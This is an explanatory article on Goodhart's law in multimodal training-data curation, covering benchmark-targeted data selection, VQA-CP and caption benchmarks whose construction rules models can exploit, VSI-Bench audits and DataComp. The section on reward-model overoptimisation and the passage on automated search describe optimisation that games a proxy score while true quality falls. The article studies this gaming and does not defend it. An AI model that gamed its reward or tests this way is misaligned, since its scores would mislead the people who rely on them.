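# Goodhart's law in multimodal data curation: when training data is tuned to benchmarks

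## How a benchmark score becomes the target of a data pipeline

Multimodal data curation is the selection and preparation of the images and text used to train an AI model. Teams usually judge a training set by training a model on it and measuring the model's scores on a collection of standard tests, called benchmarks. They prefer the training set whose model scores higher. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people make it a target. When teams choose data by benchmark scores, the law predicts that the scores will rise more than the abilities they are meant to measure, but not how much more.

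### Models, benchmarks and pipelines

Much of the early work concerns CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet (Radford et al., 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for texts. Each turns its input into a list of numbers. The two lists have equal length, and their similarity indicates how well the image and text match. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs and fills an N × N table with the similarity of every image to every text (*Generative Models*, 2026). Training raises the N entries on the diagonal, where image and text belong together, and lowers all the others.

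The result is a classifier that needs no examples of the task. To sort photographs into categories, researchers write each category name into a sentence such as "A photo of a dog", convert the sentences into numbers, and assign each photograph to the nearest sentence. They call this zero-shot classification, and their preferred test of it is ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories. They also use CLIP to curate data, because its similarity score estimates, with little computation, whether the text beside a web image describes that image.

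A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. For example, a user can show it a bar chart and ask which bar is tallest. An image-generation model produces a picture from a text prompt. For each kind of model, a benchmark is a fixed set of items with a rule for scoring the output. Because any one benchmark covers only a narrow range, teams tend to average the scores from several.

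A data pipeline is the series of steps that turn raw material into a training set. Deduplication removes repeated items. Filtering discards items that fall below some standard, mixing sets the proportion of each source in training (the data mixture), and synthetic generation adds text or images made by another model. To build the starting pool for *DataComp*, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) began with about 88 billion web addresses of images and their accompanying text. They tried to download 40 billion, obtained 16.8 billion, threw out about 19% as unsafe, removed near copies of test images, and kept a random 12.8 billion for other people to choose from.

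### Propose, train, score, keep

Gadre and colleagues set up a contest in which the model, training code and computing budget were fixed and entrants could change only the data. Most machine learning contests instead fix the data and let entrants improve the model. Each entrant proposes a dataset, trains CLIP on it with the standard code, and measures the model's average score over 38 tests.

Companies run the same loop in private. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that data teams at frontier AI companies routinely train a small model on each candidate recipe (a combination of filters, thresholds and proportions). They keep the training settings identical across recipes and recommend the best-performing recipe to a second team, which trains the full-size model. They use small models because large runs cost much more. A run at DataComp's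 smallest scale took four hours on one GPU, while a run at its largest took 81 hours on 512 GPUs.

Small runs don't always predict which data recipe will do better at a larger scale. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) tested this for text-only models, with 25 recipes and an average over ten multiple-choice benchmarks. The ranking at 150 million parameters picked the better of two recipes at one billion parameters in about 80% of pairs. Wang and colleagues found that a slight increase in the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update, reversed the order of two versions of the same web corpus. Very low learning rates made the rankings much more stable.

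So a data team works with two proxies, which are measurable quantities optimised in place of the goal. The small model's score stands in for the large model's score, which stands in for ability. Goodhart's law mainly concerns the second substitution, because better experimental practice can fix much of the first.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, wrote in a 1975 article on monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote about audits of British universities in 1997.

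*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four of the mechanisms that Goodhart's law covers. It describes a person who cares about a goal but can observe only a metric, and who accepts any option that scores above a threshold on that metric. For a data team, the options are training sets, the metric is the benchmark average, and the threshold is the best score so far.

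Regressional Goodhart occurs when the metric equals the goal plus noise. Selecting for a high metric then also selects for high noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting a basketball team on height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidates will seldom lead in skill by as much as they lead in height. In data selection, a recipe wins partly because its training run was lucky.

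Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the system into a region where the old relationship between metric and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low at speeds above those they were designed for. Similarly, a CLIP-similarity filter may help when it keeps the top half of a web crawl but do harm when it keeps only the top hundredth, if the pairs with the highest similarity are oddities such as images of the caption text.

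In the causal variant, someone intervenes in the system and breaks the link between the measure and the goal. A teacher who drills test-taking technique raises the scores on two tests and weakens the correlation between them. The equivalent in a data pipeline is adding training questions in the benchmark's multiple-choice format. Scores rise because the model has practised the format, but its ability to interpret images does not improve.

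The adversarial variant of Goodhart's law requires a second party with its own aims. In the standard example, which may be apocryphal, people in colonial India bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones. A data vendor who knows which benchmarks a customer runs could similarly fill its product with items that resemble those in the benchmarks. Automated search can produce a similar result without anyone intending it. In *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026), language models searched for faster programs, and 16 of the 53 winning solutions did not carry over to held-out tests.

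Manheim and Garrabrant regard the regressional variant of Goodhart's law as unavoidable, since no metric is exact. It is also the mildest variant, because with ordinary noise, a higher score still means improvement on the actual goal on average, though less than the score suggests. If performance on the goal falls while the score rises, that suggests another cause.

### What the highest score contains

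The score of any recipe has three parts:

score = shared ability + benchmark-specific part + noise

Shared ability would also show up on other tests of the same skill. The benchmark-specific part helps only on this test. It might be a habit of giving short answers that match the answer key, or a surplus of dog photographs, which helps on ImageNet because it includes over a hundred dog breeds. Because this part comes from the data, it reappears if the team trains with the same recipe again. Noise depends on accidents such as the network's random starting state, so it does not carry over to a new run.

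A team sees only a recipe's total score, which combines ability, the peculiarities of the benchmark and luck. Any of the three can lift a recipe to the top of the table, and the winner will usually be above average on all of them. If the parts are independent and normally distributed, each one's expected contribution to the winner's lead is proportional to its variance, the square of its spread. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves this for the two-part case of goal plus noise. With three equal spreads, a recipe that scores 3 percentage points (pp) above the average recipe is expected to get 1 pp from each part. Because variances are squares, small noise matters less than its spread suggests. If noise has half the spread of ability and there is no benchmark-specific part, noise makes up a fifth of the expected lead.

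Suppose a team tries 20 equally good recipes, and their scores differ only because each training run adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 pp. The average of the 20 scores will be close to the true value, but the team reports the highest. The expected maximum of 20 draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.87, so the winning recipe looks about 1.9 pp better than it is, even if the team reports every number correctly. The illusory gain would be 1.2 pp with five recipes and 2.5 pp with a hundred.

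In practice, recipes differ in quality. If their true quality also varies with a standard deviation of 1 pp, the observed scores have a standard deviation of 1.41 pp, and the best of 20 scores about 2.6 pp above the average. About half of that lead, 1.3 pp, is real, and the other half disappears when the team retrains the winner with a new random seed. Choosing by score is still worthwhile, because a random pick would gain nothing on average. A team that knew each recipe's true quality would gain 1.9 pp.

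For VLMs, noise of 1 pp on a single benchmark is on the high side. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.1 to 1.1 pp across three seeds of a 7-billion-parameter model. Those figures are probably too low, because all three runs used the same data order. *DLWM* (2026) reports 0.15 to 0.25 pp on four common visual benchmarks. In the text models of Magnusson and colleagues, noise reached 2 pp for some recipes. The illusory gain scales with the noise, so at 0.2 pp the best of 20 equal recipes would look less than 0.4 pp better than it is. That could explain many of the half-point gains over which papers compete, but not a gain of five points.

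Scores also depend on luck in which questions a test includes. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) puts the sampling error of a 1,000-question test at ±3.4 pp and finds that variation between training runs is roughly twice as large. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for VLMs, names question sampling as the dominant uncertainty. The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because the seed test in *VANTAGE-Bench* reran a finished model and so could not detect differences between training runs. The questions stay fixed during a search over recipes, so a recipe that happens to suit them will suit them again on every rerun. This luck therefore behaves like the benchmark-specific part, and only different questions, not more seeds, will remove it.

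All of these calculations assume normal distributions, and the assumption matters. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a metric that equals the goal plus a discrepancy. If the discrepancy is normally distributed, the law appears only in a very weak form. If it follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, enormous discrepancies are rare but not negligible. The metric and the goal then become negatively correlated among the top scores, and further selection makes things worse. A data pipeline could acquire such a tail if most recipes in a large search differ by a point or so, but one accidentally includes the benchmark's test data.

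### Contamination, targeting and selection

That accident is called contamination, the presence of test items, or near copies of them, in the training data. It is one of three ways a benchmark can influence a training set, and people often confuse them. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025), an essay on the limits of benchmarks for language models, distinguishes memorising test answers, learning the statistical regularities of a task from example problems, and guiding development by benchmark scores in general.

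Contamination lies in particular items, so the remedy is to find and delete them. The search can be laborious and can miss paraphrases, but it has a definite target.

Targeting means choosing or writing data that resembles the test. The training set may then contain no test items, so even a perfect search for copies would find nothing. The model becomes familiar with the test's subjects, wording or format, and some of that familiarity may be exactly the skill the team wanted, so deleting the data is the wrong response. The team needs a held-out benchmark, one that played no part in choosing the data and preferably has a different format, to find out how much of the gain was general. Fodor cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on the training portions of question-answering and comprehension datasets doubled performance, but fine-tuning on some benchmarks even lowered scores on others.

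Repeated scoring can tune training data to a benchmark even if the data contains no copies of the benchmark's questions and wasn't selected to resemble them. A team could draw 20 random subsets of the web, train a model on each and keep the subset whose model scores best. The benchmark would then have shaped the data through the team's choice alone. The team can guard against this by retraining on the chosen subset with new random seeds, which removes the luck of the original run, and by scoring the result on questions it has not consulted before.

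Gadre and colleagues removed near copies of test images from the pool to deal with contamination. To guard against overfitting to the public tests, they kept three test sets secret and planned to release them after a year. Neither measure would stop an entrant from picking images that look like ImageNet.

*Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025), a paper on text models, is open about its use of selection. The team filtered out overlapping word sequences, then retrained repeatedly to refine its data, and acknowledged that this made the benchmarks in the loop a proxy for progress. It argued that nobody could steer the construction of a dataset without some proxy. Gains were larger on the benchmarks in the loop, but scores on held-out ones also rose. The team attributed part of the difference to the held-out tests being harder, which is plausible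 but hard to check from the gains alone.

### Over-optimisation of reward models

The best-known measurements of Goodhart's law in machine learning come from work on making language models more helpful. Developers collect human judgements about which of two answers is better, train a second model to predict those judgements, and adjust the language model until its answers score highly on the second model. This second model, called the reward model, is a proxy for human preference. Gao and colleagues studied what happens when a language model is optimised too strongly against that proxy. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters in place of people and treated its preferences as the true ones. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used these labels to train smaller proxy reward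 models with between three million and three billion parameters.

They then optimised against each proxy in two ways and recorded both scores as they went. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. As a measure of optimisation they used d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of answers has moved from that of the original model. For best-of-n the divergence has a simple formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, in units called nats. Two curves fitted the gold score R:

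best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, α sets the initial rate of improvement and β sets the strength of the effect that eventually reverses it. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/2β, and the gold score returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and declines more gradually. Past the peak, the gold score fell while the proxy score kept rising, roughly in a straight line with d, so a developer who watched only the proxy would have seen steady progress. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then held up to n = 60,000.

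Gao and colleagues related the results to Manheim and Garrabrant's four variants of Goodhart's law. Regressional Goodhart explains why α is smaller than the slope of the proxy score. They attributed the downturn in the gold score, and most of β, to extremal Goodhart, because the optimised answers had drifted away from the kind the reward model was trained on. Regressional Goodhart could not explain the downturn, since under their assumptions about noise the gold score would have kept rising with the proxy. Larger reward models had smaller β. The researchers judged their GPT-3-generation language models too weak for adversarial strategies and warned against extrapolating to stronger models.

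Later work has extended the curves without overturning them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences directly, with no separate reward model, although a parabola in d fitted about as well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 preference comparisons. It found that the peak gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, though a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well for the smallest proxy. Growth is very slow under either form. Under the square-root form, doubling the gain from a thousand comparisons takes about a trillion. The paper also derives a matching limit on optimisation: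 the useful KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the data, and a team that goes further risks fitting the proxy's errors. It compares the process to picking the best of many normally distributed quantities from noisy feedback, which is the same problem as the 20 recipes.

### The missing curve for data selection

Nobody appears to have published such a curve for benchmark-driven data selection, showing both the targeted score and a held-out score as selection pressure increases. The closest experiment is on text. In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, Leo Gao (2021) filtered a web crawl with a simple quality classifier and trained language models on what remained. Past a certain point, stricter filtering made the models worse, and he suspected Goodhart's law. But the proxy in that experiment was the classifier's quality score and the goal was downstream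 test performance, whereas in benchmark-driven curation the tests are the proxy.

Published results each cover only one level of optimization pressure, and they disagree. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an automated search for the best data mixture for a text and code model. In a trial with three billion parameters, the mixture it found scored 15% to 54% higher than a human-designed one on six targeted benchmarks, and 39% and 35% higher on two held-out benchmarks. The average gain was 38% on the targeted benchmarks and 37% on the held-out ones, so almost all of the improvement carried over, although at least one held-out benchmark also tested coding and was therefore close to the targets. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) also reports that its mixtures did well on held-out tasks. In contrast, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining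 Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found that data matched to one standard group of benchmarks ranked first on that group but third on the held-out tasks.

Filling the gap would take relatively little compute. A thousand training runs at DataComp's smallest scale would take about 4,000 processor-hours, a tenth of one run at its largest. A smaller version of the experiment may need no new training, because Magnusson and colleagues released their models and scores. One could choose among their 25 recipes using five of the ten benchmarks, then check how the chosen recipes score on the other five. The resulting curve would be short, though, because choosing among 25 recipes amounts to about 2.3 nats of optimisation by the best-of-n formula, while Gao and colleagues followed their curve to 10 nats.

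## Visual tests whose construction rule can be learned

Many visual benchmarks are built with a simple rule, such as swapping two words in a correct caption to make a wrong one. The rule lets researchers produce thousands of items with little effort, but it also leaves a pattern that a model can learn instead of the intended skill. Researchers who know the rule can write items that don't follow it and see how much of a gain remains. This comparison is unusually clean, though these tests can't supply the missing curve of targeted against held-out scores.

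Two of the three cases below are historical. VQA-CP dates from 2017 and the tests with altered captions from 2022, and both measured models much weaker than today's. The third, a method for auditing a benchmark before its release, appeared in November 2025. A year later, researchers were still using the repaired test it produced.

### VQA-CP and its reversed answers

In visual question answering (VQA), a model answers a question about a photograph. Models in 2017 usually chose from a fixed list of common answers. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, argued that such models relied heavily on the wording of the question, answering "2" to "how many", "white" to "what color is" and "yes" to "is the". These guesses often worked because the test questions had the same common answers as the training questions.

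VQA-CP, short for "changing priors", rearranges the VQA v2 dataset so that models that guess from a question's wording score poorly. Questions with the same opening words and the same correct answer all go into either the training set or the test set. For example, questions that begin "What color is the" might go into training if the answer is "white" and into the test set if it is "black". Nearly every word in the test questions also occurs in training, so that a model that uses the image has a fair chance. Accuracy fell sharply for every model tested. The winner of the 2016 VQA Challenge went from 59.7% to 36.3%, and a blind model, which gets the question but no image, went from 43.0% to 16.0%.

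Over the next three years, researchers published many methods that raised scores on VQA-CP. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing: An Example of Goodhart's Law* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) examined how these methods achieved their gains. Most of them changed the training procedure rather than the data, but as in data curation, researchers kept whatever raised the score.

Almost all of the methods benefited from how Agrawal and colleagues built the test. For questions that open with the same words, answers that are common in training are rare in the test, so the two distributions are roughly inverted. A method that pushes a model away from the answer suggested by the wording will therefore gain on VQA-CP, whether or not the model makes better use of the image. VQA-CP also has no official validation set, and most teams tuned their settings on the test set. Teams did check that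 their methods still worked on ordinary questions, but only after retraining on VQA v2. That dataset pairs each question with two images that have different answers, which makes "yes" and "no" about equally common. A method that reverses the usual answer has little to reverse there, so it looks harmless.

Teney and colleagues made the point with baselines that have no practical use. One ignores the image. It counts how often each answer follows each of 65 question openings in the training set, inverts the counts, and draws an answer at random in proportion to the result. If 90% of the training answers to "Is there a" are "yes", it answers "no" 90% of the time. Another takes a standard trained model and discards its top answer. A more serious baseline, which resembles the published methods, adds a copy of each training question with a random image and penalises the model for giving the correct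 answer to the copy.

The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, that Teney and colleagues reported for models trained on VQA-CP. The last column shows accuracy on 8,000 questions they held out from the training set, so the common answers are the same as in the training data.

| Method | Test: yes/no | Test: number | Test: other | Test: all | Held-back training questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
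| Standard model | 43.0 | 12.2 | 44.0 | 38.8 | 64.7 |
| Best published method overall | 72.6 | 31.1 | 47.0 | 52.0 | not reported |
| Random guesses, inverted | 83.3 | 49.3 | 0.0 | 31.8 | 24.4 |
| Top answer struck out | 82.4 | 27.6 | 22.3 | 40.6 | 30.9 |
| Random-image training | 83.9 | 41.6 | 44.2 | 55.4 | 54.2 |

Random guessing beat every published method on yes/no and number questions. It failed on the other questions, which have too many possible answers for guessing to work. Random-image training had a higher overall score than every published method in the comparison, but it lowered the score on the held-back questions by 10.5 percentage points. After the customary retraining on VQA v2, the drop appeared to be only 2.7 points.

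Striking out a model's top answer reverses its answers to yes/no questions, so a model that gets 43% of them right should get no more than about 57% right afterward. The table shows 82%, probably because Teney and colleagues followed the field's usual practice and reported each model at the point in training where its test score was highest. A half-trained model that nearly always gives the common answer is almost always wrong on VQA-CP, so reversing its answers makes it almost always right. Choosing the stopping point on the test set can therefore raise a score by tens of points.

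These baselines show that yes/no and number scores on VQA-CP do not measure use of the image, but they leave open whether the published methods worked only by reversal. Some of the progress looks real on the "other" questions, which are much harder to guess. When researchers trained and tested on those questions alone, unshuffling, an earlier method, gained 4.7 pp on the test and lost only 0.8 pp on held-out questions. Random-image training gained 2.0 pp on the test and lost 2.3 pp on the held-out questions.

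Teney and colleagues wanted to keep VQA-CP. They recommended scoring the same trained model on both the test set and 8,000 held-back questions, focusing on the "other" questions, tuning baselines as carefully as the new method, and averaging small gains over several random seeds. For future benchmarks, they proposed several test sets with different kinds and degrees of shift, since a trick that works for one kind is unlikely to work for all of them. They also suggested pairs of nearly identical items with different answers.

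Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, then measured how much of the progress carried over to other questions. They searched the VQA v2 training set for crude rules that predict the answer. One rule answers "tennis" if the question contains "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket. They collected the 63,298 validation questions on which every matching rule gives the wrong answer, such as a question about the soccer field behind a tennis player. Then they tested seven methods for reducing bias, six of which had raised a standard model's score on VQA-CP by 4 to 19 pp. On the collected questions, three methods lowered the score and none raised it by more than 0.5 pp. The largest gain came from random-image training, which had raised the score on VQA-CP by 15.6 pp.

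That is a very low rate of carry-over, although the comparison is imperfect because the training set changed along with the test. Dancette and colleagues trained every method on VQA v2, where balanced answers leave such methods less to correct. Still, VQA v2 is the kind of ordinary data people would use in practice. *Roses Are Red, Violets Are Blue... but Should Vqa Expect Them To?* (2020) describes a similar experiment with rare answers in another dataset. According to the survey *Visual Question Answering* (2023), none of the bias-reduction techniques in that experiment improved accuracy on the rare answers.

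### Captions with swapped words

The second case concerns training data directly. Researchers suspected that CLIP treats a caption as a bag of words, and so barely distinguishes "the horse is eating the grass" from "the grass is eating the horse". *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with a benchmark called ARO. Each of its more than 50,000 items has an image, a correct caption and one or more wrong captions with the same words in a different order. Some wrong captions swap the two things in a relation, others swap two adjectives ("the open cat and the crouched door"), and others shuffle the whole caption.

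Ma, Hong and colleagues (2022) covered more kinds of error in *CREPE*. They replaced a word, swapped two words of the same type, or added a negation. To improve plausibility, they used one language model to pick the most sensible replacements and another to remove faulty swaps.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also proposed a remedy, NegCLIP. They made a wrong caption from each correct one by swapping nouns, adjectives or verb phrases, and added it to the training batch. Each batch of N images then has 2N captions, and training lowers the similarity of each image to its own altered caption. They also added similar-looking images to each batch. Fine-tuning CLIP this way on COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, raised accuracy from 63% to 81% on ARO's relation items and from 62% to 71% on its adjective items. Accuracy on shuffled COCO captions rose from 46% to 86%. Performance on standard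 image classification and retrieval did not drop much.

The training captions and the test captions came from nearly the same procedure. Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *SugarCrepe* that this procedure often produces nonsense, such as "the grass is eating the horse", which can be rejected without seeing the picture. They had two text-only models, one rating plausibility and the other grammar, each choose the caption it rated higher. On nine of ten tasks from ARO, CREPE and a similar benchmark, at least one of them beat all 17 CLIP models tested. On ARO's adjective items, the plausibility model scored 82.6%, against 63.4% for the best CLIP model.

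To repair the items, Hsieh and colleagues first asked ChatGPT for wrong captions that were fluent and made sense, such as "a man standing in front of a laptop computer" for a man who is sitting. They checked the results by hand and removed captions that were true of the image. They then measured how strongly each of the two text-only models preferred the right caption to the wrong one, and placed each item on a grid by those two preferences. Each cell has an opposite cell, where the preferences are equally strong but in the other direction. Keeping equal numbers of items from both cells cancelled the models' advantage, and their accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance. The finished test, SugarCrepe, has 7,512 items.

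For a fair comparison, Hsieh and colleagues also recreated the older kinds of wrong caption for COCO photographs, with two choices per item as in SugarCrepe. The table below shows the gain in percentage points from adding wrong captions to the training data when the type of error in training matches the type in the test. Each gain is the accuracy they report for NegCLIP minus the accuracy they report for a CLIP model trained on the same COCO data without wrong captions.

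| Training | Type of error | Gain on rule-made items | Gain on SugarCrepe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | Replaced word | 17.5 | 3.5 |
| Fine-tuned | Swapped words | 25.7 | 5.4 |
| From scratch | Replaced word | 19.1 | 4.8 |
| From scratch | Swapped words | 32.3 | 8.0 |

Between a fifth and a quarter of each gain carried over to SugarCrepe. A lack of room for improvement doesn't explain the difference. On items with replaced words, fine-tuned NegCLIP closed almost the whole gap to human accuracy when the items were rule-made, but only a quarter of the gap on SugarCrepe. Training on negations gave the most extreme result, raising accuracy from 61% to 99.5% on rule-made negations but by only 0.3 pp on SugarCrepe's nearest equivalent, captions with an added detail.

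Fine-tuned NegCLIP scored 7.5 percentage points higher than the original CLIP on SugarCrepe's word-replacement tests, but ordinary fine-tuning on COCO accounts for 4.0 of those points. A team that didn't use ordinary fine-tuning as a baseline would credit the deliberately incorrect captions in NegCLIP's training data with about twice their real effect.

Even the surviving part may not reflect an understanding of images. In *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) audited 17 benchmarks of this kind, including SugarCrepe. They trained a captioning model on web data and COCO, then tested it without the images by selecting the caption to which it assigned the higher probability per word. It averaged 82.4% on SugarCrepe, against 72.9% for a CLIP model that was given the images. On the swapped-word items, its accuracy works out to about 77%, slightly above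 the 76% of the best NegCLIP model.

The repair removed only the differences that its two text-only models could detect. The grammar model behind the filter scored 52.7% on SugarCrepe, but two closely related models scored 68% and a different language model scored 79.5%. Some of the remaining cues are as simple as caption length. Adding an object makes a caption longer, and each extra word lowers the total probability that a language model assigns to it. On items with an added object, choosing the caption to which an off-the-shelf language model assigned the higher total probability gave the right answer 92% of the time.

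Udandarao and colleagues therefore advise against relying on a filter. They recommend drawing right and wrong captions from the same source and offering several of each. They also recommend making the model match several captions to several images at once, which a text-only method cannot do.

A high score on ARO or CREPE is therefore poor evidence that a model understands how the parts of a scene relate. A low score is still informative. In the runs by Hsieh and colleagues, a standard CLIP model got 51% of ARO's relation items right, rather than the 63% first reported, and guessing gives 50%. The model evidently used neither the image nor the oddness of the wrong captions. It is unclear whether NegCLIP chose its answers from the captions alone, because showing that this is possible doesn't show that the model did it. Hsieh and colleagues infer that it did from the small gains on repaired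 items, which is reasonable but indirect.

### Training on the test set to audit it

SugarCrepe's makers had to guess which regularities to look for. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to find such regularities. The paper, whose title is deliberately provocative, is for people who build benchmarks and want to know, before release, how much of the test a model could learn to answer without the visual input.

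The usual safeguard is a blind test, which the benchmark suite DatBench uses to count questions answerable without the image. It detects what a model can already answer from general knowledge, but not what a model could learn from patterns in the benchmark itself. Those patterns can be strong, as in two benchmarks whose questions were generated from templates. In VSI-Bench, which tests spatial understanding with videos of indoor scenes, more than half of the counting questions have the answer 2. In CV-Bench, which asks about counts, positions and depth in still images, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 depth questions that mention them.

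Brown and colleagues use ordinary cross-validation with the images left out. They take the text of every question, with its answer options, and divide the questions at random into five parts. They fine-tune a text-only language model with 7 billion parameters on four of the parts, including the correct answers, and test it on the fifth. They repeat this until each part has been tested, so every question is scored by a model that never trained on it. This score, which they call the question's bias score, is the probability the model gives to the right option for a multiple-choice question, and a measure of how close the answer is for a numerical one. The average over all questions estimates how much of the benchmark can be solved from text alone. Subtracting the same model's average before fine-tuning gives the part it learned from the test. The procedure takes 36 minutes on one modern GPU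 for VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions.

Fine-tuning raised the blind model's score by 17.9 pp on VSI-Bench, from 24.7 to 42.7, and by 13.1 pp on CV-Bench, which the data company DatologyAI later used as a held-out test. On MMMU, which requires expert knowledge, the score fell by 0.7 pp. GPT-4o still answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the image, so MMMU is also partly solvable blind, but mainly through subject knowledge. New training data in MMMU's style would teach a model few answer patterns.

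The ordinary blind test, which involves no fine-tuning, can miss this difference. Before fine-tuning, the text-only model scored about the same on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions (25.5) as on MMStar (24.2), a benchmark whose makers had selected questions that need the image. Fine-tuning raised its score by 13.6 percentage points on the VSI-Bench questions and by 5.4 on MMStar.

These figures are approximate. The gain on CV-Bench varied between about 13 and 18 pp when Brown and colleagues repeated the procedure. MMMU showed a small loss when they measured probability but a gain of 5.4 pp when they measured accuracy. A stronger text model might gain more on any of the benchmarks. The VSI-Bench result is more robust, as the gain fell only to 17.0 pp when they kept all questions about each scene in the same part of the data.

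Real models don't train on test answers, so the audit alone doesn't show that anyone's score is inflated. To test for inflation, Brown and colleagues made 10,000 training questions with VSI-Bench's templates, using rooms that don't appear in the test, so the data targeted the benchmark without contamination. Fine-tuning a video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on these questions raised its VSI-Bench score by 20.4 pp, from 36.7 to 57.1. When they withheld the video, the score still rose by 18.8 pp, from 25.9 to 44.7.

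The 18.8-point blind gain is what the model could have achieved from text, and it overlaps to an unknown extent with what the model learned to see. A model with the video may measure the table it can see, and fall back on the usual size of tables only when the video is missing. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that 18.8 of the 20.4 points are fake, but it does prove that a 20-point gain on VSI-Bench is no evidence of better spatial vision unless the blind score is reported with it.

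Brown and colleagues then removed the most guessable questions, using hand-written filters for each question type. One filter removes questions about objects whose size is close to the average for their category. The dishwashers in VSI-Bench, for example, are 90 cm in their longest dimension, give or take 3 cm. The result, VSI-Bench-Debiased, keeps 2,362 of the 5,130 questions. The fine-tuned model's blind score drops from 44.7 to 32.0 on this version, while its score with video drops less, from 57.1 to 48.7.

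Choosing questions that are hard to guess will always lower blind scores, so the gap between scores with and without visual input is better evidence. That gap widened from 12.4 to 16.7 pp, but stayed at 12.4 pp when the same number of questions was removed at random. An automatic version, which repeatedly removes the questions with the highest bias scores and recomputes the scores of the rest, widened the gap to between 14.1 and 14.7 pp when applied within each question type. On MMMU, the same approach did no better than random removal, as expected from the audit.

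Fine-tuning on the 10,000 template questions still raises the blind score on the debiased test, from 20.3 to 32.0. The filters removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones, which changes what the test measures. Brown and colleagues did not repeat their audit on the reduced set and advise treating it as a separate test rather than a replacement.

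Later papers have relied more heavily on the debiased version of VSI-Bench. *SIMS-V* (2025) describes training data from simulated scenes, designed as a practice set for VSI-Bench. Two models trained on it improved by 7.7% and 5.4% on the debiased version, which the paper presents as confirmation of genuine visual reasoning. But LLaVA-Video gained 11.7 pp on the same questions without any video, so a gain of that size can't by itself rule out shortcuts. *Ouroboros-Spatial* (2026) reports two models that score 62.7 and 63.3 on VSI-Bench and lose 6.3 pp each on the debiased version. It is encouraging that they keep most of their score, but the size of the drop is little evidence about shortcuts, because five models with neither fine-tuning on template questions nor a focus on spatial tasks lost between 2 and 7 pp in tests by Brown and colleagues.

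*SpatialDuet* (2026) uses the debiased questions more cautiously. It uses them only to rescore answers that its system had already given, and not to guide any design choices. This rescoring would not detect shortcuts that survived the filters.

Results are worse on tests from other sources. *Beyond 3D VQAs* (2026) compares several VLMs specialised in spatial questions with the general models they started from. The specialised models scored substantially higher on VSI-Bench but up to 7.7% lower on other spatial benchmarks, including MMSI-Bench and SpaceVista. The paper attributes this to memorised patterns in the training datasets. But narrow fine-tuning can also make a model lose skills it had before, and a lower score on another benchmark could result from either.

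## DataComp: filtering web images to raise ImageNet accuracy

Researchers wrote the altered captions for NegCLIP and the template questions for VSI-Bench, so they could make them as similar to the test as they wanted. Entrants in DataComp's main track can only choose among images and captions that other people put on the web, but they still have plenty of ways to target a benchmark. Between 2023 and 2025, the filters went from checking whether a caption fits its image to learning directly from the benchmarks' training sets.

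### What entrants may use

Gadre and colleagues provided pools of four sizes, from 12.8 million to 12.8 billion image-text pairs. At each size, the model sees as many training examples as the pool has pairs, regardless of how many pairs the entrant keeps. An entrant who keeps the whole medium pool of 128 million pairs trains on each pair once, while one who keeps a fifth of it trains on each pair about five times with the same compute. Entrants may also list a pair more than once. Filtering therefore determines how a fixed number of training examples is divided among the images, so using some images more means using others less.

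The 38 tests include ImageNet and six variants of it, such as a set of sketches. In others, the model classifies satellite images, textures, pet breeds, handwritten digits or tissue that may contain metastatic cancer. In a few, it matches photographs with captions, a task called retrieval. The final score is a plain average, so a test with ten categories counts as much as one with a thousand.

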